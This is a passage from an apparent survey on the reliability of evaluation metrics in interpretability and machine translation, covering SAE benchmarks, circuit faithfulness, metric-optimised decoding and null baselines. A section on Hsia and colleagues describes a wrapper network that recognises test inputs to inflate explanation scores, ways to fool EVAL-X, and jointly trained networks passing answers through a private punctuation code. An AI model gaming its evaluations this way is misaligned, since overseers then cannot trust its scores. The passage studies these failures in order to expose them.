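before the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. (The 2.78 allows for estimating s from only five runs.)

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, top 10 deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, top 500 deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |
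| TPP, top 50 deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Most of these thresholds are small enough for practical use, except for TPP, where a gap must be nearly as large as the score itself before it is more meaningful than a one-point gain in BLEU.

Chanin's second test assumed that an SAE should improve with training. Chanin saved 28 checkpoints from each of four SAEs, which had deliberately different designs and were each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 features deleted, SCR and TPP scores, which should have risen, both fell as training went on. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of 10 deleted features.

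Developers more often compare versions of a single design, so Chanin also trained four such versions, three times each with different seeds. A metric's scores could then vary with the version, the seed, and the point in training at which they were measured. The version accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variation in only 7 of 34 metrics. If the scores were pure noise, a metric would pass that threshold less than once in a thousand times. Chanin counts each setting separately, so SCR and TPP make up 14 of the 34. Four of the seven were basic measures from the reconstruction group. The others were sae-probes with one feature and with five, and the part of RAVEL that checks whether other facts stay the same.

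The metrics also ranked the versions differently. The average rank correlation between two metrics was 0.44 across the four different designs and 0.08 across the four similar versions. For the similar versions, the correlation between sparse probing with one feature and sparse probing with ten was −0.4.

The four similar versions may be about equally good, in which case a metric would be right not to separate them. They do differ in how well they reconstruct activations, in the same order for all three seeds, but better reconstruction need not mean more meaningful features. We would have to test the metrics on SAEs of known quality to tell whether they are insensitive or there is no difference to detect.

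### Quality that can be calculated

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes this possible by using synthetic activations. The version in the audit has 16,384 true feature directions. For each data point, a program chooses which features are active, gives each a strength and adds up the directions. Two thirds of the features belong to families, in which a child can be active only if its parent is active and its siblings are not. Researchers can train an SAE on only the sums, then pair each direction it learns with a true one and average the cosine similarities, which are 1 for a perfect match.

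These data are built to satisfy the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test", because an SAE design that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a language model. A design that passes may still fail on a language model if the model stores some concepts in another way.

For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The test excludes automated interpretation and RAVEL because they need real text. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and true quality.

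| Features deleted | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

With 500 deletions, SCR thus tends to rank better SAEs lower. It does best with 10, but even there it ranked an oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin's oracle was an SAE with exactly the right directions and activations for the 4,096 features it had room for. It probably scored poorly because it needs only one or two features for the unwanted concept, so at least eight of the ten deletions remove unrelated features. A poorer SAE that spreads the concept over ten features would lose fewer unrelated ones. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative as the number of deletions grows.

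TPP's correlation with true quality improves with more deletions, but with 500 deletions its scores fell during training on the real model. With 10 deletions, the correlation was higher when the test concerned features the SAEs had no room for (+0.42) than when it concerned features they could have learned (−0.03).

The results depend on the artificial data, though. Chanin repeated the test on three variants in which features were active more or less often or varied more in strength. Among the five SAEs trained on each variant, SCR's correlation with quality at 10 deletions ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. TPP did much better than before, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.77, but each was computed over nine SAEs that included three deliberately broken ones and an oracle. Such extremes make a high correlation easier to get, as two very bad translation systems did for BLEU. TPP's noise and its decline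 during training are therefore stronger evidence against it than the results on artificial data.

Sae-probes did best overall. Its scores hardly changed between runs, rose throughout training, and separated the four designs more clearly than any metric except the reconstruction measures. Chanin credits its larger number of datasets and more careful fitting, both of which should be possible for other metrics too. Sparse probing in general also correlated with true quality on the artificial data, at 0.49 to 0.87 when the classifier could use 16 features. But scores hit a ceiling on the easiest tasks, where nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

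Another of Chanin's experiments revealed a kind of fault that the best metric misses. Chanin took a good SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled the directions in its decoder, so that each feature was paired with the wrong direction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation gave it almost the same scores as before, because they use only the encoder. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. An SAE with random weights scored below the intact one on all six metrics. Chanin advises developers to avoid SCR and TPP, which seems right given how erratic they are. But a developer who relied on sae-probes alone could miss a fault in the decoder, so it makes sense to report RAVEL as well.

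### Choosing between circuits of the same size

The behaviour of the model on new inputs can also serve as a criterion. Barez and colleagues propose a test with people, who try to predict what a model will do on unseen inputs. The value of an explanation is the difference it makes to their accuracy:

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | without explanation).

Researchers can test circuits without people by checking whether a circuit gives the same answers as the whole model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) used this check to test whether faithfulness scores pick the better of two circuits. It compared only circuits of the same size to keep the comparison fair.

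Their faithfulness score F compares the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to each possible answer y. For one prompt it is

F = −Σ p_model(y) × log(p_model(y) / p_circuit(y)),

which is 0 for a perfect match and negative otherwise. They averaged it over 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts they measured Q, the percentage of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model, mistakes included. (For a task that asks for a year later than a given one, Q was the percentage of valid answers.) They call it misranking when F favours the circuit with the lower Q.

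They first made circuits by hand, so that a search method could not cause any errors. They took known circuits for 14 tasks, ten from InterpBench and four from published analyses of language models, and replaced some of the components with others from outside the circuit. When they replaced all activations outside a circuit with activations from other prompts, F misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of the pairs on the four language-model tasks.

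Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods (ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP) 30 times on each task. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep through training. The table covers pairs of circuits that the same method found for one of the four language-model tasks. The loss is the average difference in Q among the misranked pairs. The last column shows the results when they calculated F with zeros outside the circuit instead of activations from other prompts.

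| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in Q | Misranked pairs with zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% |

The losses in the third column are small. With 100 test prompts, one point is a single prompt, and another hundred prompts could easily reverse a gap that small. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap for these counts, so some of the misranking is probably noise in Q. The larger mistakes are harder to dismiss as noise. Among the circuits they had edited by hand for the language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs involved a loss of at least five points. Two other faithfulness scores, based on gaps between logits and between probabilities, did about as badly as F on the circuits from the search methods.

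### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues trace the problem to the way researchers isolate a circuit. An attention head inside the circuit may normally receive a signal from a component outside it. During the test, researchers replace that signal with one from a different prompt, an average, or zero, so the head calculates something it might never calculate in normal use. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. A circuit can then score well because it still works with strange inputs, even if another circuit is closer to what the model does.

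How accurately F ranks circuits depends heavily on what replaces the activations. On the task about years, F misranked 4.4 per cent of the hand-edited pairs when activations were replaced with those from other prompts and 53.4 per cent when they were replaced with zeros, although the circuits and their Q values were the same. On the Mary-and-John task, averages did much worse than zeros when one of the two circuits was the published one, so no single replacement is safest for every task.

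To test their explanation, the researchers selected 100 pairs that F misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They restored some of the signals from outside the circuit to the values that the intact model computes for the same prompt, without changing the two circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random choices of signals. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one choice made F rank the circuit with the higher Q first on both the original and held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of signals was enough, typically the outside inputs to a single component.

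With fifty attempts, some successes could be due to chance, although the second set of prompts removes many of these. The 96 would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. The 60 small repairs are the most informative, because a repair that restores most signals leaves both circuits running in a nearly intact model. Geng and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a better score, since the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed.

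### Whether held-out behaviour is a fair yardstick

All these misranking rates take Q as the standard, but Q has weaknesses too. Researchers calculate it by running the circuit while replacing activations outside it with activations from other prompts, so context distortion also affects Q. Q also counts only the top answer, so a circuit that closely matches the model's probabilities can lose a point when two answers are nearly tied, while a cruder circuit gets the answer right even though it may not describe the model better.

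Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce a model's answers without having found its mechanism. In defence of Q, they show that it generally falls as they replace more of a known circuit. On the Mary-and-John task, it drops from 99 per cent for the published circuit to 48 per cent after they replace three quarters of the components. Q can therefore distinguish a good circuit from a badly damaged one, but most of the pairs from the search methods are much closer than that.

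The InterpBench networks can be used to test Q, because their makers planted a known circuit in each one. In nine of the ten networks, the circuits that EAP-IG found had a higher average Q than the planted circuit, and in the tenth both reached 100 per cent. In one network, the planted circuit scored 97.8 per cent, and the circuits found by each of the four search methods scored higher on average. Either Q can be higher for a wrong circuit than for the right one, or these networks do some of their computation outside the planted circuits.

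## Experiments in which a score is the target

A metric can rank existing translations or explanations well and still be a bad target, because optimising for it produces outputs unlike those it was validated on. Some researchers have tested this by optimising for a metric, then checking the results with people or with other metrics. Most of these experiments concern translation, where developers began to optimise for BLEU within about two years of IBM's report.

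### Error rate training

A phrase-based translation system can produce many translations of a sentence and has to choose one. It scores each candidate on several features. One might measure how natural the candidate is as English, another how well its phrases match the source, and a third its length. The candidate's total is

λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + … + λₘhₘ,

where each h is a feature and each λ is its weight. The system outputs the candidate with the highest total, so its translations depend on the weights. Developers at first chose weights that made the reference translations as probable as possible. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed choosing the weights that give the best score on a metric, and for most developers that metric was BLEU. The procedure has four steps:

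1. Translate a development set with some starting weights, and keep a list of the best candidates for each sentence.
2. Find the weights for which the top candidates on these lists have the highest BLEU score.
3. Translate the set again with the new weights, and add any new candidates to the lists.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no new candidates appear.

The second step is difficult because a small change in a weight usually leaves every top candidate in place, so BLEU doesn't change and there is no gradient to follow. Och's solution uses the fact that each candidate's total changes linearly with any one weight, λ. Suppose three candidates for a sentence have totals of 2, 1 + λ and 2λ − 1. The first wins while λ is below 1, the second between 1 and 2, and the third above 2. If the winner for another sentence changes at 1.5, there are four intervals, and BLEU is constant within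 each. The computer calculates BLEU once per interval, sets λ to a value in the best one and moves on to another weight. The search can still stop at weights that aren't the best overall, so developers usually start it from many random points.

### Tuning one system to different metrics

*The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) used this procedure to tune a Chinese and an Arabic system to various metrics. These included TER, which counts edits, and METEOR, which accepts synonyms and different word endings and, in its standard form, gives recall more weight than precision. The table shows the results for Chinese into English.

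| Tuned to | BLEU | TER (lower is better) | METEOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 31.8 | 76.8 | 43.3 |
| TER | 28.8 | 71.3 | 38.7 |
| METEOR | 30.0 | 84.7 | 44.7 |

Each version scores best on the metric it was tuned to, so a team could make any of the three look like the winner by choosing which metric to report. The version tuned to BLEU loses the least on the other two metrics.

The researchers then paid people online to compare translations of 200 sentences from each language. For Chinese, people chose the version tuned to BLEU over the one tuned to TERp 57.5 per cent of the time, even though earlier studies had found that both TERp and TER, the metric it refines, agreed with human judgement better than BLEU did. For Arabic, people chose the BLEU version over one tuned to a form of METEOR 62 per cent of the time. Most other differences were too small to be statistically significant.

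The Arabic result is stronger than the Chinese one, whose p-value of 0.02 is not remarkable among 25 published comparisons. Tuning to TERp was also unstable. When Cer and colleagues repeated it five times from different starting points, the systems' BLEU scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, against 0.3 for systems tuned to BLEU. The judges may therefore have seen translations from a bad run. Still, a metric that often produces bad runs is a poor target for developers, even if it agrees well with judges on finished translations.

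The following year, WMT11 (2011) ran an invitation-only trial to get metric developers to work on this problem. Six teams tuned the same Urdu-to-English system, each to its own metric, and judges compared the results with a version tuned to BLEU. The BLEU version won or tied 79 per cent of its comparisons. Five of the other versions did nearly as well, with 68 to 76 per cent. Almost half the comparisons were ties, and counting only outright wins moved one version from near the bottom to near the top. The organisers suspected that people can't reliably distinguish between bad translations, and translations from Urdu were still bad. The designers of one of the metrics repeated the experiment on three European language pairs, and judges noticed a difference from the BLEU version.

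The sixth metric led to long, garbled translations that won or tied only 5 per cent of the time. The organisers thought a programming error might be responsible. Whatever the cause, the weights alone were enough to make the system translate this badly.

BLEU held up well as a target, even though it is easy to construct nonsense with a high score, partly because tuning can only choose among sentences the system is already likely to produce. Cer and colleagues' systems also had only 14 and 16 weights to adjust. The brevity penalty blocks the easiest trick, since without it a system would probably learn to produce absurdly short translations. Among the candidates that remain, the one that shares more word sequences with a human translation is usually somewhat better.

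### Letting a metric choose the translation

Neural systems made it possible to optimise much harder. A neural translation system assigns a probability to every possible sentence, and developers usually take a sentence close to the most probable one, which they find with a procedure called beam search. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric instead. The system generates a set of random candidates, and the metric compares each candidate with all the others as if they were reference translations. The output is

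the candidate h with the highest value of (1/N) × (u(h, y₁) + u(h, y₂) + … + u(h, y_N)),

where u is the metric and the y are the N candidates serving as references. Say there are three candidates, and the metric gives 0.6 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. Leaving out comparisons of a candidate with itself, A has the highest average, 0.55, and becomes the translation. The system's weights don't change at all.

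Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) tried this in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* with 1,000 candidates per sentence, which takes a million comparisons for each sentence. Their metrics included an older and a newer version of BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings. Professional translators then marked the errors in the chosen translations. The table gives the figures for English into German, including those for a second human translation scored the same way as the machine output.

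| Translation | BLEU | Older BLEURT | Newer BLEURT | Error score from translators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 31.5 | 37.1 | 75.6 | 0.39 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 26.8 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| Chosen by BLEU | 34.7 | 23.4 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| Chosen by older BLEURT | 29.2 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| Chosen by newer BLEURT | 25.4 | 43.9 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

Optimising for BLEURT improved the translations. With the older version, the error score fell by almost a quarter, a statistically significant improvement. BLEU fell by 5 points, so a team that relied on it would have rejected the change. Choosing translations by BLEU helped slightly, but not significantly, which fits the experience with error rate training.

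But BLEURT greatly overstates the improvement. The older version closed 28 per cent of the gap between beam search and the human translation according to the translators, but more than 200 per cent according to its own score. Its translations therefore scored much better on BLEURT than the human one, even though their error score was four times as high.

The benefit also depended on the candidates. With a smaller translation network, choosing by the newer BLEURT raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered the translators' average rating from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. Reference-free metrics did even worse. When Freitag and colleagues used a reference-free version of COMET to pick the best of the 1,000 candidates from the larger network, the COMET score rose from 10.9 to 12.8 and the human rating fell from 4.47 to 3.44. Some of the chosen sentences had nothing to do with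 the source text. MBR decoding usually rejects such sentences because they don't resemble the other candidates.

MBR decoding can therefore also reveal faults in a metric. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used COMET to choose among 100 candidate translations for German and English sentences. In one chosen translation, a musician leaves a band in 1980, although the year in the source is 1970 and most candidates for such sentences had the right numbers. When BLEU was used to choose, 4.4 per cent of numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2 per cent for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6 per cent for a 2021 version trained on the more careful error annotations by experts. Names had similar problems.

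An earlier test at WMT had missed this weakness. In that test, COMET mostly scored a correct translation higher than a copy with one number changed. In practice, candidates differ in many ways at once, and COMET gives a wrong year too little weight compared with slightly better phrasing. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on artificial examples of such mistakes, which reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

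### Switching to another metric

Many teams knew not to evaluate a system with the metric they had optimised, so they evaluated it with a different one. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested whether this is enough. They generated 128 candidate translations of each sentence with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and used various metrics to choose among them. Their baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step.

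Choosing translations with MetricX, a learned metric that estimates errors, lowered the MetricX error estimate from 1.58 to 0.66. The score from a COMET-family metric also improved, rising from 82.3 to 85.5. BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1, but by then many researchers would have attributed the drop to BLEU being an old metric.

The researchers then had people mark errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations selected using a single metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding, and some were significantly worse. For example, people rated the translations selected using a reference-free version of MetricX below those from greedy decoding, while six learned metrics, including MetricX, scored them higher. Checking the result with a second learned metric had therefore made a false improvement look confirmed.

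In one Chinese passage, a buyer phones to ask whether an order has been sent, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding translated this correctly, if a little clumsily. MetricX and the related COMET metric both selected a smoother sentence in which the item is out of stock. MetricX compares a candidate only with the other candidates and ignores the source, so it can give a high score to an invented detail that fits well with many of them.

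This result conflicts with Freitag and colleagues' earlier finding that people liked translations chosen by BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that learned metrics used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, and that the loss of accuracy matters more now that language models are already fluent. Raters even scored Gemini's greedy translations above the professional references. Their explanation seems plausible, though each translation had only one rater. Optimisation helped least with a weak system, whose candidates included many bad sentences that the metric could score wrongly, and with a strong system, which had little room to improve.

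Combining metrics worked better. For each sentence, the researchers ranked the 128 candidates by every metric in a group and chose the candidate with the best average rank. The most successful group mixed learned metrics with older ones, including BLEU, and people rated its choices significantly higher than the output of greedy decoding. In the seller example, two other metrics gave the out-of-stock version a low score, which was enough to reject it. Averaging helps when metrics make different mistakes, so an unfashionable metric can still be worth keeping.

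### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem metric interference, which occurs whenever developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. The paper compares two common ways this happens.

The milder experiment uses metrics to filter training data. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model four times, each time on 80,000 example translations from a pool of 10 million. They picked one set at random and each of the other three with a different learned metric. For English into Chinese, nearly every metric, old or new, scored the models trained on selected examples above the one trained on random examples. But each of the three selection metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, so the scores couldn't show which selection was best.

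Decoding caused more distortion. When COMET chose among 20 candidates from a translation model, its average score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU dropped from 44.5 to 40.2. Pombal and colleagues examined individual translations to find the source of the disagreement. They first replaced a small translation model with a large one, an improvement made without using any metric. COMET and chrF, a metric based on short letter sequences, moved in the same direction for over 70 per cent of translations. When COMET instead chose among the small model's candidates, about a third of the translations got a higher COMET score and a lower chrF score. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by nearly 2 points. Ordinarily, people would prefer a system with a lead that large about 95 per cent of the time.

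Choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though by less. Human ratings from WMT's 2024 competition confirmed that COMET overrates translations it has helped to choose. The language model Prometheus 2 had the same problem when used as a judge. When it chose the Chinese-to-English translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET's fell. Automated interpretation could have this problem too, because language models both write the descriptions of features and test them.

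Competition organisers have to rank such entries alongside the others. In 2024, WMT's organisers ranked systems automatically with AutoRank, which combines several metrics. This dilutes the bias of a single metric but does less about biases the metrics share. Pombal and colleagues instead propose correcting the scores. They learn to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using only systems that made no use of COMET. For a system that did use COMET, they replace its real COMET score with the predicted one. On WMT's 2024 data, this ranked systems more accurately than AutoRank, but it requires organisers to know which metric each team used. Systems that used COMET may also be part of the reason COMET fell behind BLEU in WMT's 2025 comparison.

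### A network that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues carried out a similar experiment on explanations, but more aggressively. Their first targets were comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two word-deletion scores, which ERASER uses. In symbols, with x for the full text, e for the highlighted words and f for the network's confidence in its original answer,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e) and sufficiency = f(e) − f(x).

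If c is the network's confidence f(x) on the full text, comprehensiveness has a maximum of c, reached when confidence falls to 0 without the highlighted words. Sufficiency has a maximum of 1 − c, reached when confidence rises to 1 on the highlighted words alone. Their sum is therefore at most 1. Neither maximum measures how the network processes the full text.

This can be exploited, because a text with words missing is easy to recognise. The researchers trained a second network to classify an input as a complete text, a set of highlighted words or the remainder. For the last two, it also identifies which answer the highlights belong to. They then put a wrapper around the original network. For a complete text, the original network answers as usual. For highlighted words alone, the wrapper assigns full confidence to the original answer, and for a remainder, it assigns none.

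On complete film reviews, the wrapped network gives the same answers as the original, and the highlighting methods pick out the same words. The table shows how wrapping affects the scores when each method highlights a tenth of the text. LIME and integrated gradients are standard methods, and attention uses the weights that a transformer's heads give each word.

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Sum of both scores before | Sum of both scores after |
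| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

With the wrapper, random highlights scored higher than every method did without it. (Hsia and colleagues print the same figures for random highlights on a second dataset, so one set may be a copying error, but the other methods improved there too.) The scores fall short of their maximum mainly because the detector sometimes misjudges an input.

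The metrics measure the wrapped network's behaviour correctly, since its confidence does collapse without the highlighted words. But that collapse doesn't show how the network handles complete reviews, which it processes differently. Chan and colleagues recommended these two scores in 2022 because they usually separated serious explanations from random ones. That result holds for ordinary networks, but it doesn't show that the scores are reliable for a network built to exploit them.

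### Highlights that carry the answer

The second target was a metric designed to prevent another kind of cheating. In some systems, one network selects a few words from a text and a second network classifies the text from those words alone. If developers train the two networks together, the first can classify the text itself and encode the answer in its selection, for instance by selecting a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. The second network then classifies perfectly from a punctuation mark, so the selected words can fail to show the reasons for the answer even though the second network sees nothing else.

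EVAL-X is meant to catch this. It is a separate network that learns to classify reviews with random words missing, so it has had no chance to learn the private code. Hsia and colleagues count the problem as detected when accuracy on the picked words drops by more than 10 per cent from the original system to EVAL-X.

Their simplest way around it uses word counts. They record the classifier's answer for a review, then pick the words in the review that are most typical of that answer in the training data, without looking at how the classifier reached it. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, close enough to the original classifier's 92.5 per cent to pass. With 100 words, the difference disappeared.

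The other way is to use EVAL-X to find the words. Anyone with a copy can try the words in a review one by one until EVAL-X gives the desired answer, then submit that word as the explanation. Someone without a copy can train several similar networks, because the training method and data are public, and pick words by majority vote. Explanations made this way passed the accuracy test once they were 50 words long.

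The word-count trick is less damaging if the highlights only have to justify the answer, which was closer to the aim of EVAL-X's designers. Words typical of positive reviews are some evidence that a review is positive, but they are poor evidence about the classifier, since two classifiers that gave the same answer for different reasons would get the same highlights.

### Optimising without cheating

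Hsia and colleagues reject the objection that no honest researcher would submit the wrapper. They argue that a benchmark exists to encourage researchers to optimise its metric within the rules, and if the result is worthless, they think the benchmark is at fault. They contrast such a benchmark with ImageNet, a test of image recognition, where lowering the error rate required real advances.

However, the wrapper works only if entrants supply the network as well as the explanation, so organisers can block it by choosing the network themselves. MIB's organisers do this, so entrants can't add a detector. This rule doesn't stop the tricks for EVAL-X, which change only the explanation.

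A score can fail without anyone trying to cheat. The teams that used COMET or BLEURT to choose translations wanted better translations, and in 2021 they got them. COMET's failure to penalize wrong years was not deliberate. The private code of full stops and commas is an illustration, but several researchers had found the problem behind it when they trained the two networks together. Training rewards the pair for correct answers, and an easy way to get them is for one network to pass the answer to the other.

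Recent interpretability research contains similar cases. A team that trained a flexible alignment map like those of Sutter and colleagues, and looked only at the swap score, could easily have reported the map in good faith. Selecting sparse autoencoders by score carries the same risk. In Chanin's test on artificial data, a developer who kept the autoencoder that scored best on spurious correlation removal would have discarded the one with exactly the right features.

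However, the competing autoencoders came from ordinary training rather than from repeated attempts to raise that score. The test shows that selection could go wrong, but not how often it has in published work. Translation researchers can measure this problem better because they can optimise a system for one metric and then ask people to judge its translations. The nearest equivalent for interpretability would be to tune a method on one score and then test it on networks with a planted circuit or on data with known features.

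## Random and trivial baselines that score well

Researchers can also test a metric by scoring something that should do badly, which requires neither optimising for the metric nor knowing the right answers. This null baseline might be an explanation of an untrained network, or one sentence submitted as the answer to every question in a test. If the baseline scores about as well as a serious method, the method's high score is no evidence that it has the quality the metric is meant to measure, because only the gap between the two scores is evidence of that.

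In a famous null baseline from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar check and proposes a formal test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights. If the trained network beats every copy, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05.

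### One caption for every picture

In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) tried something like this on BLEU and four other metrics. They first checked whether the metrics score human writing higher than system output. Each text, picture or video in their data came with several human translations or captions. They scored each human version against the remaining ones, then scored a system's output against the same sets. For translation, the system was Google Translate.

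| Average BLEU | People | System |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese news into English (NIST 2008) | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| English captions for pictures (COCO) | 19.5 | 30.3 |
| English captions for videos (VATEX) | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| Chinese captions for videos (VATEX) | 17.3 | 25.3 |

The system had a higher BLEU score than the people every time. The people scored slightly higher on METEOR for translation and for English video captions. In IBM's first test of BLEU, the human translators had scored far above the programs. A likely reason for the reversal is that trained systems tend towards common phrasing, which overlaps with almost anyone's wording, while people phrase things in their own ways. Caglayan and colleagues advise against using such comparisons to claim that a system has reached human level.

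They then searched each dataset's training texts for the single sentence that gets the highest BLEU score when used as the answer to every test item.

| Dataset | Sentence | Its BLEU | BLEU of a strong system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSVD (videos) | A man is playing | 30.6 | 47.9 |
| VATEX (videos, in Chinese) | In a room, a man in black is dancing | 21.7 | 32.6 |
| COCO (pictures) | A pizza is sitting on top of a table | 9.1 | 34.4 |
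| DailyDialog (conversation) | Where do you want to go? | 3.8 | 6.2 |

On a Japanese version of COCO, a single sentence about a skier scored 16.3, more than the 12.7 for machine translations of English captions. The MSVD result is so high partly because each video has up to 41 reference captions, which give even a vague sentence many chances to match. On CIDEr, a captioning metric that gives less weight to common phrases, "A man is playing" scored only 0.15, against 0.78 for the strong system.

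The search used the test references, so these sentences score higher than an arbitrary one would. The researchers also give no single-sentence score for translation. It would probably be much lower, because news sentences have less in common than captions do. But the experiment shows where useful scores begin. On MSVD, a system can ignore the video and still get a BLEU score only slightly below 35.

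Common words account for much of the effect. When Caglayan and colleagues replaced every "a" in a set of human captions with a placeholder, BLEU fell from about 20 to 9. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen content words lowered it only to 14, and changing every "woman" to "man" reduced the original score by a third of a point.

### Explaining an untrained network

In interpretability, the classic null test concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a network's output. Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks' weights in 2018, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites their finding that the maps can still look plausible. A map that hardly changes after randomisation mostly reflects the input rather than what the network learned.

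*The Dead Salmons* also reports a misleading result for text. A simple classifier given the activations of a BERT network with random weights can predict better than chance whether a film review is positive. The random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so the classifier itself can learn that "awful" appears in bad reviews.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained SAEs on the original and on several randomised versions, including one with the weights from before training. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used each description to judge whether marked words in new texts activated that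 feature.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a word got a new random vector every time it appeared, and there the scores were close to chance. So the metric does notice when there is nothing to find. A random network that receives ordinary text does contain something to find, because the text itself has structure. If an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives

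Wx = (WD)z,

which is a sparse sum with the same coefficients and new directions. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in small experiments these did not destroy the sparsity and may even have increased it.

Commenters on an online forum discussing the paper point out that many features from random networks respond to a single word. These are the easiest features to describe and predict. In 2023, Anthropic tested a one-layer model with random weights and found many such features, along with others its researchers could not interpret. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained networks, but stayed tied to one or a few in randomised ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports only small similarities between the features of a trained Pythia model and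 those of a randomised one.

Training therefore does change the features, but the average score doesn't show it. Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They have since retitled it to attribute the result to a flaw in the metrics, which fits the evidence better.

### Freezing half of an autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained three baselines alongside ordinary SAEs:

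- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to. The SAE learns the directions and how strong a response must be to count.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, everything learns, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The third baseline was based on how SAEs behave early in ordinary training. After 5 per cent of the training steps, most of an SAE's directions had barely moved, but it already explained 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 86 per cent at the end of training.

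The table gives results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 features active at a time. Random guessing would give a probing accuracy of 0.5. "Causal editing" refers to the RAVEL test on facts about cities.

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
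| Sparse probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

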